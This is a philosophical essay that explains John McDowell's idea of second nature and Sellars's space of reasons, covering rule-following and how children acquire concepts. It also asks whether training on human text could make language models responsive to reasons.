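# Second nature, the space of reasons and language models trained on human text

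## Explaining thought by reasons and explaining events by laws

In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell uses "second nature" for the stable ways of thinking and acting that people acquire by growing up in a language and a culture, including the ability to believe and do things for reasons. He holds that this ability belongs to human nature, although the natural sciences cannot explain it in the way that physics explains a falling stone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, and one can ask whether this training gives them anything similar. Philosophers have written little that connects McDowell to language models, so most claims about what his view implies for them go beyond what he has said. His view depends on a distinction between explaining thought by reasons and explaining events by laws.

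A woman shuts a window. When asked why, she says the room is cold. Her answer explains her action by giving reasons for it: she feels the cold, she would like to be warm, and the open window lets the cold in. Someone could challenge her answer by suggesting that the room is warm and she has a fever, or that the room is cold but the fumes from wet paint on the walls are worse than the draught.

A physiologist can explain the same event without mentioning the woman's reasons. Receptors in her skin fired as the temperature fell, signals travelled to her brain, motor neurons fired, and the muscles of her arm contracted and moved the window. This is what regularly happens when a body and the air around it are in those states. A motor neuron can malfunction, but it can't be judged reasonable or unreasonable. Both explanations can be true of the same movement, so the truth of the physiologist's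 explanation is no reason to say that the woman is wrong about why she moved the window.

### The space of reasons and the realm of law

The phrase "the space of reasons", which philosophers now use for the first kind of explanation, comes from Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). Tyler Burge called it the most influential paper of its period (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Wilfrid Sellars*). Sellars considers a man called Jones who looks at something green and says "This is green." For the remark to express knowledge, Jones must be reliable: he must tend to say it when he is looking at a green thing in good conditions, and not otherwise. Reliability is not enough, since a thermometer is reliable too, so Sellars adds a second requirement. The remark must have authority, in the sense that others could infer from it that something green is there, and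 Jones must recognise that authority by knowing that remarks of this kind, in conditions of this kind, are good signs of green things. He therefore cannot know by looking that something is green unless he knows a good many other things as well.

Sellars concludes in section 36 that to call any state knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and are able to justify it. The space is a metaphor for a network of relations in which one thing justifies, supports or counts against another. If a room is cold, for example, that is a reason to shut the window, and if the thermometer shows 26 degrees, that is a reason to doubt that the room is cold. Someone who knows something could defend it with such reasons if challenged.

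McDowell contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of law, his term for nature as the natural sciences describe it when they bring events under laws. For example, we understand a falling window sash by seeing it as an instance of how unsupported bodies regularly move.

In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) admits that *Mind and World* drew this contrast too simply, as if every explanation cited either reasons or laws. Neither kind of explanation fits a dog chasing a squirrel, since we don't explain the chase by mechanics and the dog isn't weighing considerations. He still holds that explaining by reasons is unlike every other kind of explanation, however little the other kinds have in common. McDowell does not apply this correction to machines, but it implies that showing physics to be a clumsy way to explain a system is not enough to show that the system responds to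 reasons. The best explanation of a total in a spreadsheet cites the formulas rather than the laws of electricity, but the spreadsheet still has no reasons.

Animals are harder to place. McDowell grants that an animal running from a predator is doing what it makes sense to do, that the danger is a reason for it to run, and that its behaviour is in this way akin to ours. But he holds that the animal does not respond to the danger *as* a reason. To do that, it would have to step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it ought to. The woman can do this when the cold inclines her to shut the window, and she can decide that the cold is not a good reason to shut it while the paint is wet. McDowell thinks that language makes this stepping back possible, and that only language users therefore occupy the space of reasons in its primary sense. He uses "responsiveness to reasons" for this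 more demanding ability.

### Why belief and desire are not an early neuroscience

Section 36 is about knowledge, but McDowell points out that Sellars puts much more than knowledge into the space of reasons. Something's merely looking red to a person belongs there, as do a person's thinking of a celestial city, beliefs and desires. McDowell connects this with the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who said that our concepts of such states work under a "constitutive ideal of rationality". When we credit people with beliefs and desires, according to Davidson, we are already fitting what they do and say into a reasonable pattern. If somebody claims that the woman believes the room is cold, but she then takes off her jersey, fans herself and complains of the heat, her behaviour counts against the claim, whatever a scan of her brain shows.

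This distinction matters because some philosophers, called eliminative materialists, suspect that beliefs and desires do not exist. They think our ancestors could not see into the skull and so guessed at inner causes of behaviour, much as chemists once guessed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Neuroscience may find nothing in the brain that matches beliefs and desires, and they think it should then replace them, as oxygen replaced phlogiston. If Davidson and McDowell are right, this is a bad comparison. Oxygen replaced phlogiston because it does the same job of explaining burning, and does it better. When we say that a woman got up because she thought the room was cold, we are making sense of her as someone who had a reason to get up. On their view, a theory of neurons cannot replace that explanation because it does not make sense of her in this way.

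The argument is weaker in some places than it looks. An eliminative materialist can accept that beliefs will never line up with states of the brain, since that was half of the complaint against beliefs. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that we attribute beliefs for a different purpose, but we also use them to predict. Told that the woman finds the room cold, most people would expect her to shut the window. The natural reply is that we predict this by first judging what it would be sensible for her to do. That seems right as a description of what we do, but it doesn't show that we could never do without such judgements.

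The American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected more bluntly to the step from "different" to "irreducible". In his London Review of Books piece on *Mind and World*, he complained that a careless reader might think somebody had proved that reasons cannot be reduced to natural science, when nobody had. Fodor is right about this. McDowell takes from Davidson the suggestion that reasons form such a peculiar pattern that there is no prospect of defining belief and desire in terms from outside it. This is a fairly good ground for expecting reduction to fail, but it does not prove that reduction is impossible.

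Sellars is an awkward ally here, because he treats thoughts as posits, at least in his account of how people could have come to the idea of them. Later in the same essay he imagines ancestors who can talk about public objects and about one another's speech, but have no words for anything inner. A genius among them, again called Jones, introduces thoughts as posits in a theory that explains behaviour. These posits differ from phlogiston because Jones models them on meaningful speech, on people's saying that things are so, which already has its place among reasons. Anyone who wanted to replace Jones's posits with neurons would have to explain away meaningful speech too.

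Sellars and McDowell also disagree about what counts as description. Sellars wrote that in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things". He could say this and still keep the space of reasons because, on his account, calling a state knowledge is not describing it. McDowell finds that hard to accept. We can often observe what someone knows or thinks, and Sellars himself speaks of facts here, so stating such a fact seems to count as description. But if it does, facts about reasons are facts about the world like any others, and McDowell needs an account of the natural world that includes them.

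### What *Mind and World* set out to do

*Mind and World* grew out of the John Locke Lectures, which McDowell gave at Oxford in 1991. He introduced its main idea in a 1999 lecture in Münster, which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*. In the lecture, McDowell says the book addresses a worry about how thinking can be about the world at all. This worry comes before any question about knowledge, because someone can know that a room is cold only if she can think that it is, rightly or wrongly.

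The worry comes from two ideas that are each attractive on their own. The first is that we can think about the world only if what we see and feel can show that we are wrong. The second is that an experience is a natural event, an effect of the world on our senses, and so can't justify anything, just as the activity of neurons and muscles can't. Together they imply that nobody can think about the world. Since people plainly do, at least one of the ideas must be false.

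Wright (1996), in *Human Nature?*, a critical discussion of the book, describes the resulting bind as a seesaw. One side is the Myth of the Given, Sellars's name for the mistake of supposing that a bare sensation, with no conceptual form, could justify a belief. The other is Davidson's coherentism, on which experience causes beliefs but only other beliefs can justify them. Philosophers who see the fault in one position move to the other. McDowell tries to avoid both. He holds that thought must answer to experience, but rejects the assumption that whatever is natural belongs to the realm of law. He argues that growing up in a language gives us a second nature, which is also part of nature.

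McDowell does not offer this as a theory. He describes his way of doing philosophy as therapy, meant to remove the urge to ask "How is thought about the world possible?" rather than to answer the question. When students at Münster pressed him for an account of how upbringing connects with processes that follow natural laws, he replied, in Willaschek's volume, that the "bare invocation" of upbringing was all he needed. That may be enough for his purpose, but it helps much less with a question about machines, because he doesn't list which features of an upbringing matter, and without that list we can't compare them with the training of a model.

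He also leaves another difficulty open. An event falls under a law only under a description. The woman's movement may be an instance of a law when we describe it as the contraction of muscle fibres, but not when we describe it as shutting out the cold. But if every event falls under some law when suitably described, in what sense could she have left the window open? McDowell says the simplest answer is to deny that all events fall under laws. He concedes that this leaves more to explain, because natural law very plausibly holds for the machinery beneath our thinking.

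### Language models and the question about them

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given "She shut the window because the room was", a good model assigns a high probability to "cold" and almost none to "Tuesday". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

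Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. An automatic procedure runs through text and computer code, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The result is called a base model. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a base model is good at continuing a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

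In post-training, engineers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of requests with good responses, and then on ratings and rewards that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Many current models also accept images, and companies connect them to tools such as search engines and programs that run code. A text-only model, which is trained only on text and takes only text as input, is therefore simpler than most assistants people now use.

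A child who grows up among speakers learns to treat the cold as a reason for shutting a window, and to recognize when it is a poor reason. Language models are pretrained on the writing of people who all learned to do this, including letters, court judgments and internet arguments. Could training on this writing do for a model what upbringing does for a child?

Suppose the woman types a question to an assistant and it replies that she should shut the window, because the room is cold and she has a cough. An engineer can trace the reply to the numbers in the network and the training that set them. The woman can say that the assistant took her cough into account. The engineer's explanation does not refute hers, just as the physiologist's did not refute her account of why she got up. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that, because engineers pretrained a model to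 predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

Her explanation also isn't right simply because it comes easily to her. Philosophers disagree about whether to take such talk literally. Millière and Buckner report that some think it is a plain mistake to credit models with beliefs, while others would allow it as a useful fiction. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, argue that we are as entitled to say that a model answered a question as to say that a person did, and that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. Their view is close in spirit to Davidson's. McDowell's test is stricter. We can make sense of an animal running from a predator in terms of what it wants and notices, but that isn't enough to meet his test. By his standard, the assistant would have to be able to treat the cough as a reason, which includes being able to ask whether it really is one.

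## Second nature: how reason can be natural without reducing to laws

The woman who shuts the window is an animal, and animals feel cold. According to McDowell, feeling cold also gives her something she can weigh as a reason. In Lectures IV to VI of *Mind and World*, he tries to show in seven steps how both can be true.

1. Since the seventeenth century, scientists have made sense of events by bringing them under laws. McDowell thinks this was progress, and he has no wish to go back to looking for messages in the movements of the planets.
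2. Science did this so well that people came to identify nature with the realm of law. On this view, if something is natural, laws explain it.
3. Reasons do not seem to fit there. A statement of what regularly happens doesn't show that the woman's action made sense.
4. This seems to leave two options. Either someone can restate our talk of reasons in scientific terms, or reasons lie outside nature. McDowell calls the first view bald naturalism and the second rampant platonism.
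5. But step 2 is optional. Physicists discovered laws, and they did not discover that nature contains only what laws explain.
6. People acquire ways of thinking and acting through their upbringing, for which McDowell uses the German word *Bildung*. This is an ordinary part of growing up, and in everyday English we say that such ways become second nature.
7. Responding to reasons is one of them. It is therefore natural, even if laws do not explain it.

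"Second nature" here covers the woman's ability to question her reasons, though in everyday use the phrase can suggest a mere habit, like a nervous cough. In Willaschek's Münster volume, McDowell compares acquiring this ability to the bodily changes of puberty, which nobody considers supernatural. Both are part of normal human maturation. McDowell calls his position relaxed naturalism, and sometimes naturalised platonism.

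### The two views McDowell wants to avoid

Wright explains why bald naturalism is harder to carry out than it looks, even though it seems modest because it adds nothing to what scientists already believe in. Suppose neuroscientists discover that believing the room is cold is one pattern of brain activity, that wanting to be warm is another, and that the two together regularly produce the arm movements that shut a window. They have identified the belief and the desire and found what they cause. But their description mentions only patterns of activity and leaves out that one of them is a belief *that* the room is cold, so it can't show why that belief makes shutting the window sensible. Wright thinks this redescription would mask the relation between the reason and the action. To succeed, a bald naturalist also needs scientific terms that serve the same function as "reason", "justified" and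 "mistaken", and Wright calls the idea that such terms exist "desperately implausible".

McDowell is more cautious. As the thesis chapter *Cogito and Homo sapiens* points out, he doesn't claim to refute bald naturalism, only to offer a more satisfying way out of the puzzle. At Münster he also conceded that the only bald naturalist he had argued against was a deterministic materialist, and perhaps a straw man. This concession matters because some naturalists do not rely on laws of physics. They start from biology, where a heart has the job of pumping blood and can do it badly, and they hope to explain similarly how a belief can be wrong. McDowell believes that his claim about reasons survives a richer picture of science, but he gives these naturalists no detailed answer. Wright complains that *Mind and World* brushes them aside.

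A platonist about some subject thinks that its truths are there for us to discover, as many people think about arithmetic. McDowell is a platonist about reasons in this sense. If a remark would humiliate someone, that is a reason not to make it, even for a speaker who grew up among people too coarse to notice. For McDowell, platonism becomes rampant when someone adds that the whole system of reasons is what it is independently of anything human. Our ability to detect reasons then looks like a lucky accident and seems to require an almost magical faculty. McDowell himself thinks we cannot understand what reasons are without the human ability to recognise them, and cannot understand that ability without the reasons.

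Many readers suspect there is no room for this middle position. Fodor wrote in the London Review of Books that McDowell needs to be a naturalist and a dualist at the same time, which he thought might well look hopeless. McDowell replies to such critics in the Münster volume that people who see only two options will always mistake a third for one of them, and he says he doesn't expect to convince them.

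### Aristotle's account of becoming good

McDowell takes his model of an upbringing that opens someone's eyes to reasons from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. According to Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, Aristotle's account of how people become good makes room for nature, practice and teaching, which Meno had offered as alternatives in Plato's dialogue of that name. For example, a girl's parents might make her share her sweets. At first she does it because they tell her to. With practice she learns that sharing is good, and she begins to enjoy it. Later she can say why it is good and see when it isn't, for instance when the other child is allergic to nuts. By then her liking for generous acts and her reasons for them have become inseparable. Aristotle calls the mature ability to see what a situation calls for *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and McDowell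 says that practical wisdom is second nature to its possessors.

The model is useful to McDowell because practical wisdom is a response to reasons, yet a child with the usual human potential can acquire it from adults who already have some, without anything supernatural. The girl also can't check her ethical views from a standpoint outside ethics. If someone with no sense of fairness asks her to prove that she should share, any reason she can offer already appeals to fairness or kindness. McDowell thinks the rest of our reasoning is like this too.

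He defends this last point in his essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), where he imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves hunt in packs, and a pack does well when each wolf does its part. The rational wolf can ask why it should do its part when it could hang back and eat anyway. Telling it that wolves need to cooperate doesn't answer the question, because the wolf is asking whether that need gives *it* a reason. McDowell still gives our biology a role. In a passage from the essay, quoted in Dimitrakos's *Integrating first and second nature* (2020), he says that the innate endowment of human beings must limit the second natures they can acquire.

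So when McDowell calls a way of thinking natural, he is not recommending it. He agreed at Münster that a vice is just as much second nature to its owner as a virtue. A miser's meanness may have come from his upbringing and may feel as natural to him as generosity does to the girl. *Elevating Human Being* (2017) reports that critics fault the view for not using human nature as a standard for judging how people live. McDowell accepts this consequence. To decide whether the miser or the girl is right, he says, we have to think about money, need and friendship, using the outlook we already have and correcting it as we go. Following the philosopher Otto Neurath, he compares this to repairing a ship at sea.

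Aristotle might not have recognised all this. McDowell admits that the idea of second nature is only implicit in Aristotle, and Sharpe (2012), in *Changing Aristotle's mind and world*, criticises McDowell's reading, which includes the claim that Aristotle did not rest his ethics on a theory of human nature. If that claim is wrong, McDowell loses Aristotle's support, but he could keep his own view of second nature.

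Schuringa objects that McDowell uses "second nature" both for practical wisdom and for the particular ethical outlook that someone absorbs from a culture. Such outlooks compete with one another, but Schuringa argues that practical wisdom has no competitors and stays the same as outlooks vary. If he is right, absorbing the habits of a culture is a different achievement from being able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

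At Münster, McDowell also conceded that a dog that has learned to roll over on command has a second nature, and that we need no special kind of explanation to understand it. So responding to reasons requires a second nature, but having one isn't enough. McDowell did not apply this to machines, but it follows that if training gives a language model stable ways of continuing a text, that alone doesn't make the model responsive to reasons, just as learning to roll over doesn't make the dog responsive to them.

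### What enables thinking and what constitutes it

None of this explains the brain's role in thinking, which McDowell takes up in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994). There he criticises Daniel Dennett for describing perception as parts of the brain passing information to one another. One of his examples comes from a well-known 1959 paper on frog vision, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". McDowell thinks that the frog's eye, if it tells anyone anything, tells the frog. It is the frog that notices a fly and snaps at it, and the cells in its eye and brain make this possible.

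McDowell therefore distinguishes an enabling question from a constitutive one. The enabling question is what makes it possible for a frog to notice flies, and physiologists answer it by describing cells and signals. The constitutive question is what it *is* for a frog to notice a fly, and to answer it we have to describe the whole animal, its surroundings and the importance of flies in its life. For the woman, the enabling question is how her skin, nerves and brain allow her to think that the room is cold. The constitutive question is what her thinking this consists in, and he would answer by describing what she takes to support the thought and what she would do if it turned out to be false.

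The distinction answers an objection that Paul Bartha and Steven Savitt published in 1998. *Cogito and Homo sapiens* reports their argument that although second nature belongs to the space of reasons, human perception and reasoning depend on physical processes, which belong to the realm of law, so second nature must belong there too. The two domains are then not separate, and McDowell faces the same problem as Descartes, who made mind and body so different that he couldn't explain how they interact. The chapter replies that the physical processes enable perception and reasoning without constituting them. That seems right. A violinist, for example, needs a violin made of wood, but studying wood doesn't teach us what a sonata is.

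Some facts about mechanism still matter, because they can show that a person lacks an ability that thinking involves. Suppose surgeons found a device in the woman's head that looked up every answer she gave in a list somebody else had written. Most people would decide that she had never weighed anything. It would matter for the same reason if she would have given the same answer however strong the reasons against it. By contrast, learning only that her head was full of cells exchanging chemicals would not help us decide whether she thinks, because that is true of everyone.

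McDowell doesn't apply this to language models, but the application is fairly direct. "The model only multiplies numbers" is an enabling description at its most general. Neither that description nor the discovery of an impressive mechanism inside the model is by itself evidence about whether the model responds to reasons. A description of the mechanism bears on that question only so far as it shows what the model can and cannot do with reasons.

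### What "not reducible" means

McDowell's claim that reasons do not reduce to what natural science describes could mean several things, and the differences affect what neuroscience could show.

The claim that reason is natural but doesn't reduce to laws could mean that no laws govern our thinking. McDowell is drawn to this view. In a 2006 passage that Dimitrakos quotes, he said he was happy to suppose that some happenings in nature fall under laws and others don't, because freedom is at work in them. Dimitrakos advises readers to resist the impression this gives, and interprets McDowell as distinguishing two ways of making things intelligible, both of which apply to a single natural world. This interpretation may be too charitable to the passage, but it is a better position. The seven steps require only that laws do not supply the explanation that reasons supply, which could be true even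 if every event fell under laws.

It could also mean that beliefs are not identical with brain states. Davidson thought that every mental event is also a physical event, although no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. McDowell's argument leaves room for such identities, but he objects that they don't show why an action made sense. Wright repeats this objection against bald naturalism.

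McDowell leaves enabling explanations, which explain how people manage to think, to scientists. He therefore has no reason to believe that scientists can't give them, although the claim that reason doesn't reduce to laws could also be read that way.

The narrower claim that survives is that an explanation in scientific terms doesn't show that what someone thought or did was sensible, or even that it seemed sensible to her. Neuroscientists could still discover a lot, including that people are often wrong about their own reasons. If a hypnotist told the woman to shut the window when the clock struck nine, and she shut it then, the cold was probably not her reason, even if she sincerely says it was.

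Dimitrakos thinks that McDowell should worry less about neuroscience than about psychology and the social sciences, because these study what people believe and do. He imagines a woman who believes that God created humans in their present form, and whose stated reason is that the theory of evolution has gaps. A sociologist explains that she believes it because she grew up in a community held together by its religion. If this explanation is better than hers, and sociologists and psychologists find equally good ones for one belief after another, will reasons eventually disappear?

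Dimitrakos argues that they will not, because replacing an explanation is something people do for reasons. The sociologist has to think that the evidence supports her account. The believer can also come to accept the sociologist's account, which gives the believer one more reason to be suspicious of what her community taught her. He concludes that someone's space of reasons grows each time this happens.

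Dimitrakos's argument is a good one against the idea that reasons will disappear one at a time. It is less effective against an eliminative materialist, who can say that we describe evidence and acceptance in terms of reasons only because we have no better vocabulary yet. The argument shows that we can't do without talk of reasons now, when we argue about whether to give it up. It doesn't settle whether our descendants could do without it, and it is hard to say what they would do instead of believing and arguing.

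McDowell also doesn't explain how a thought and the activity of neurons can both cause the same movement. He holds that reasons can be causes, so the woman's thought that the room was cold caused her to get up. But if the activity of her neurons was enough to move her, it is unclear what her thought added. He can reply that the two explanations answer different questions, but many people who accept the idea of reasons will still want to know how the two causes fit together.

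### Whether a reminder is enough

Wright's main complaint is that McDowell names second nature without explaining it. McDowell needs to show how his view differs from rampant platonism, and Wright finds three suggestions in the text: that ethical truths depend on the contingencies of human life, that an ordinary upbringing is enough to introduce people to them, and that people with such an upbringing can in principle recognise them. Wright asks why a rampant platonist should reject any of these. Someone who believes in a supernatural faculty for detecting goodness could say that an ordinary childhood activates it. The point about contingency also looks hard to extend to logic, which McDowell wants the same account to cover. If human needs were different, different things might be good for us, but a contradiction still couldn't be true.

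McDowell replies that "naturalised platonism" is only shorthand for a reminder that people learn to give and weigh reasons as they grow up, and that nobody finds this spooky until philosophy persuades them to. He made much the same point again in his Aquinas Lecture (McDowell 2011), where he proposed to free us from philosophical anxiety by recalling a less restrictive idea of the natural.

*Cogito and Homo sapiens* defends McDowell by comparing rampant platonism with radical scepticism. Nobody can refute the sceptic who says we might be dreaming, so the sensible course is to show that we have no good reason to agree. The chapter adds that Wright makes his demand because he is himself a bald naturalist, which is odd given what Wright says about bald naturalism. The comparison also helps less than it seems to, because Wright is mainly asking how the two kinds of platonism differ, and we need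 to know that before we can prefer one of them.

Wright says he would be satisfied with an account of reasons like the one some philosophers of mathematics give of numbers. These philosophers begin by asking how statements about numbers get their meaning and what standards we use to judge them true, rather than what sort of thing a number is. If those questions have good answers, they think no further question remains about where numbers are or how we detect them. McDowell doesn't think he owes anyone such an account of reasons.

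Whether the reminder is enough depends on what is bothering the reader. A reminder of how children grow up is a fair way to correct the mistaken view that reasons must be either reducible or ghostly because they don't appear in physics. Other readers want to know how a creature that can't respond to reasons becomes one that can. Dimitrakos calls this the transition problem and thinks that McDowell can decline it. A physicist, a chemist and a biologist can all describe the same brain, and the biologist doesn't first have to explain how life came from lifeless matter. But biologists do want to know how life began, and they have learned something about it. McDowell can reasonably say that he doesn't need to answer the question about reasons, but he has given no argument that it is a bad question. At Münster he even withdrew his remark in *Mind and World* that second nature gives reason a "foothold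 in the realm of law", which had seemed to promise part of an answer.

Forman (2008), in *Autonomy as Second Nature*, argues that the Aristotelian model makes this worry worse. McDowell says that our conceptual capacities are autonomous, meaning we can't break them down into elements that make sense apart from those capacities. That makes it hard to see how anyone could acquire them. The example of the girl who learns to share doesn't explain this. She already understands what her parents tell her, knows which sweets are hers, and can see that the other child is disappointed, so her parents are improving abilities she already has. An infant learning a first language has, on McDowell's view, no concepts yet to improve, and Aristotle doesn't explain how it gets its first ones.

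## How upbringing in a language gives a child concepts

The girl who learned to share her sweets could already talk, but Forman's worry is about the stage before she could. McDowell discusses that stage only in a few pages at the end of *Mind and World*. He thinks the most important part of an upbringing is learning a first language, because a child who learns one takes in much more than words. He describes the language as a "prior embodiment of mindedness" that the child encounters, and as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what".

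A child who learns the word "cough" today also learns that coughs spread, that a bad one is a reason to stay at home, and that smoke makes it worse. A child in 1600 might have learned that a cough came from too much phlegm, one of the four fluids that physicians thought governed health. Each child picked this up with the word, from other people who had noticed things, argued about them and got some of them wrong. All this exists in what speakers go on to say about a cough and in which objections they raise and accept, not in a written list.

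The German philosopher Rüdiger Bubner made a similar point about culture in general, in an essay on McDowell that Giesinger (2007) quotes in *Bildung als Zugang zur Welt*. According to Bubner, cultural structures and their norms are in place long before anyone finds a role within them. He also stressed that such forms of life continue only as long as mature people take part in them wholeheartedly, and McDowell commended him for this.

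### Following a rule without interpreting it

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars shows why someone with no language can't start acquiring one by learning its rules, such as the rule that English speakers call tomatoes and post boxes "red".

1. Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules.
2. To obey a rule, and not just happen to do what it requires, a learner has to understand it.
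3. A rule for using the word "red" is a sentence about the word "red". To understand it, she needs a language for talking about words.
4. But that language has rules too, so she needs another language in which to understand those, and so on without end.

On this supposition nobody would ever learn to speak.

Wittgenstein found a related regress that arises for people who can already talk. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines a pupil who has learned to add two but writes 1000, 1004, 1008. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. His teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil may interpret the explanation oddly too. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would need another, and no action would be right or wrong according to the rule.

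In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), McDowell reads Wittgenstein as rejecting the assumption that understanding is always interpretation. Wittgenstein says in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that we show it in particular cases by what we call following the rule and going against it. For example, a woman who sees a tomato and says "red" usually does so without consulting anything.

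McDowell thinks we can't explain what it is to use a word correctly if we suppose that, at bottom, there are only trained reactions. On that view, people make similar sounds in similar circumstances and feel confident about it. He finds accounts of this kind in the American philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein and in an earlier book by Wright. If we describe speakers only as making similar sounds, then someone who calls a lime red has done something unusual, and the others may frown, but she hasn't made a mistake, and people who call it green haven't got it right either.

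McDowell's alternative comes from Wittgenstein's remarks about a signpost. Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with a walker's turning right, and answers that the walker has been trained to react to it that way. An imagined critic objects that this explains only what caused the turn. Wittgenstein replies that people go by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts. The walker can therefore turn without thinking and still be following the sign, because the turn belongs to a custom in which turning left would be a mistake.

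Some readers object that McDowell brings back the platonism that Wittgenstein was attacking, and the objection carries some weight in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*. If the custom settles that cherries are red whatever anyone goes on to say, it looks rather like the rails running invisibly to infinity that Wittgenstein made fun of. McDowell can answer that the custom is something people do, and that only people who have grown up in it can tell what it requires. Wright found this middle position hard to distinguish from rampant platonism, so the answer probably won't satisfy anyone who shares his doubts. But one can give up McDowell's reading without holding that correct use is whatever the community agrees on.

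### How adults train a child to use a word

Sellars avoids his own regress by arguing that a learner can follow a pattern without either obeying a rule or conforming to it by accident. His example is the dance a bee performs in the hive after finding nectar, which indicates where the nectar is. Each movement happens because it is part of that pattern, since bees that danced this way fed their hives better and their descendants inherited the dance. But the bee has no idea of the pattern and doesn't intend it. Sellars calls this "pattern-governed behaviour". Adults produce it in children through encouragement and discouragement, as natural selection did in bees.

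In "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), Sellars distinguishes rules about what somebody ought to *do* from rules about how something ought to *be*. "Clocks ought to strike on the hour" is a rule of the second kind. Clocks can't understand it, but it implies that people who do understand it ought to keep clocks in order. Adults enforce the same kind of rule when they teach a child to speak, such as the rule that children ought to be ready to say "red" when they look at red things in good light. The child doesn't have to understand this rule, because her parents do.

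Sellars compares using a language to playing a game, and distinguishes moves into the language, within it and out of it. A child learns all three kinds of move with the word "red".

In a language-entry move, a speaker responds to a situation with a word. For example, a father holds up a red brick and says "red", and his daughter repeats it. When she also calls an orange "red", he tells her it's orange. After some weeks she says "red" about tomatoes, fire engines and other red things, and rarely about anything else, as a parrot could also learn to do.

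An intra-linguistic move goes from words to other words. The girl learns that if the ball is red it has a colour, that if it is red all over it isn't green, and that the red strawberries are ripe and the green ones aren't. When she says that her jumper is red and green all over, her brother laughs at her.

A language-exit move goes from words to action. For example, a child says "I'll have the red cup" and picks up the red cup. If she picks up the blue one instead, her mother may point out that this isn't what she said.

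Even then the girl's grasp of "red" is shaky, because things don't always look the colour they are. Sellars tells a story about John, who sells ties. When his shop gets electric light, John calls a tie green, and a friend takes it outside and shows him that it is blue. John eventually learns to say that the tie *looks* green in the shop. So to use "red" as adults do, the girl has to know something about how lighting affects the way colours look, and how to check what colour a thing is. Sellars concludes that although a child acquires the habits one at a time, she doesn't have the concept of red until she has many other concepts.

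Later, the girl hears her little brother call an orange red, tells him it isn't, and puts it next to a tomato to show him. She is now enforcing the rule that her father enforced with her, and she can give a reason. In Sellars's account, people begin as subjects of a rule and later see that others meet it. Robert Brandom, who taught at Pittsburgh with McDowell, later built a theory of meaning on how speakers keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to.

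Sellars's account fits fairly well with McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein. The girl's first "red" is a trained response, and she follows no rule in giving it. But it already counts as right or wrong, because people who understand the difference are teaching her a custom.

### Whether a learner needs concepts to learn concepts

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept. To find out what "red" means, a child has to guess that it applies to red things and then check the guess against examples. But she can't make the guess unless she can already think about things as red. Fodor concluded that basic concepts must be inborn, and that learning a language only attaches words to them.

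The reply is that the girl didn't guess. She already responded differently to red and green things, so adults could shape her responses. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, gives the example of children who prefer blocks of certain colours before they know any colour words. Without some difference of this kind in how children respond, she says, adults would have nothing to strengthen or correct. She thinks McDowell can accept this, since reaching for the red block isn't yet thinking that the block is red.

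Tumulty also considers how an infant can respond to things that exist only because older people already have the concepts, such as greetings and taking turns. Much of what a child learns about is like this, and it is harder to explain than colours, which would be there without us. Tumulty answers that a child can consume something before she can help to produce it. A baby enjoys waving goodbye long before she could keep up the custom or explain it.

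A version of the circle also threatens Sellars's claim that Jones must know that his reports are reliable. It seems that Jones could only find this out by observing that he had got colours right in the past, and those observations would already have to be knowledge. Sellars answers in section 37 of "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" that Jones can now remember that there was something green in front of him on those occasions, and treat this as evidence, even if he didn't know it at the time. Remarks that were trained responses when he made them can become evidence once he is able to use them that way.

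These replies show that children could get from responses to concepts without circularity, but they don't explain the change itself. Fodor could say that if encouraging one response doesn't produce the thought that something is red, it is unclear why encouraging a few hundred connected responses should. Wittgenstein's remark in *On Certainty*, "Light dawns gradually over the whole", seems true of how children develop, and it is a good reason not to look for the day on which the girl acquired the concept, but it doesn't explain how she acquired it. The replies therefore reduce Forman's worry without removing it.

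### How much of the work language does

McDowell compared learning to respond to reasons with puberty to show that it involves nothing supernatural. Pietroski (1996), in *Critical Notice*, a review of *Mind and World*, had already used the same comparison against him. Adolescents' bodies won't change properly without enough food, but the changes depend mostly on their genes, and nobody teaches them to grow. Perhaps children start to weigh reasons at a certain age in much the same way, and need to grow up among speakers only in the way they need food. Pietroski thinks scientists have to find out how much is inborn, and that McDowell is too quick to speak of learning and tradition.

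Pietroski also complains that McDowell's appeal to language doesn't explain anything. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky study the sounds, grammar and meanings that an individual speaker has mastered. Pietroski says they had learned a great deal in forty years without explaining much about how an animal becomes rational. McDowell means something richer by "language", which includes knowing what is a reason for what. But acquiring a language in this sense is the same thing as becoming at home in the space of reasons, so saying that children get there by acquiring a language doesn't explain how they do it.

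Sellars's account partly answers this, because it breaks McDowell's rich notion of language into parts. A child who formed perfectly grammatical sentences about red things, but drew no conclusions from them and never acted on them, would have what Chomsky studies without having the concept of red. The history of the word "cough" also helps McDowell. Children born in 1600 had much the same genes as children born now but learned different things about what a cough is a reason for, so at least that part of the store must come from other people.

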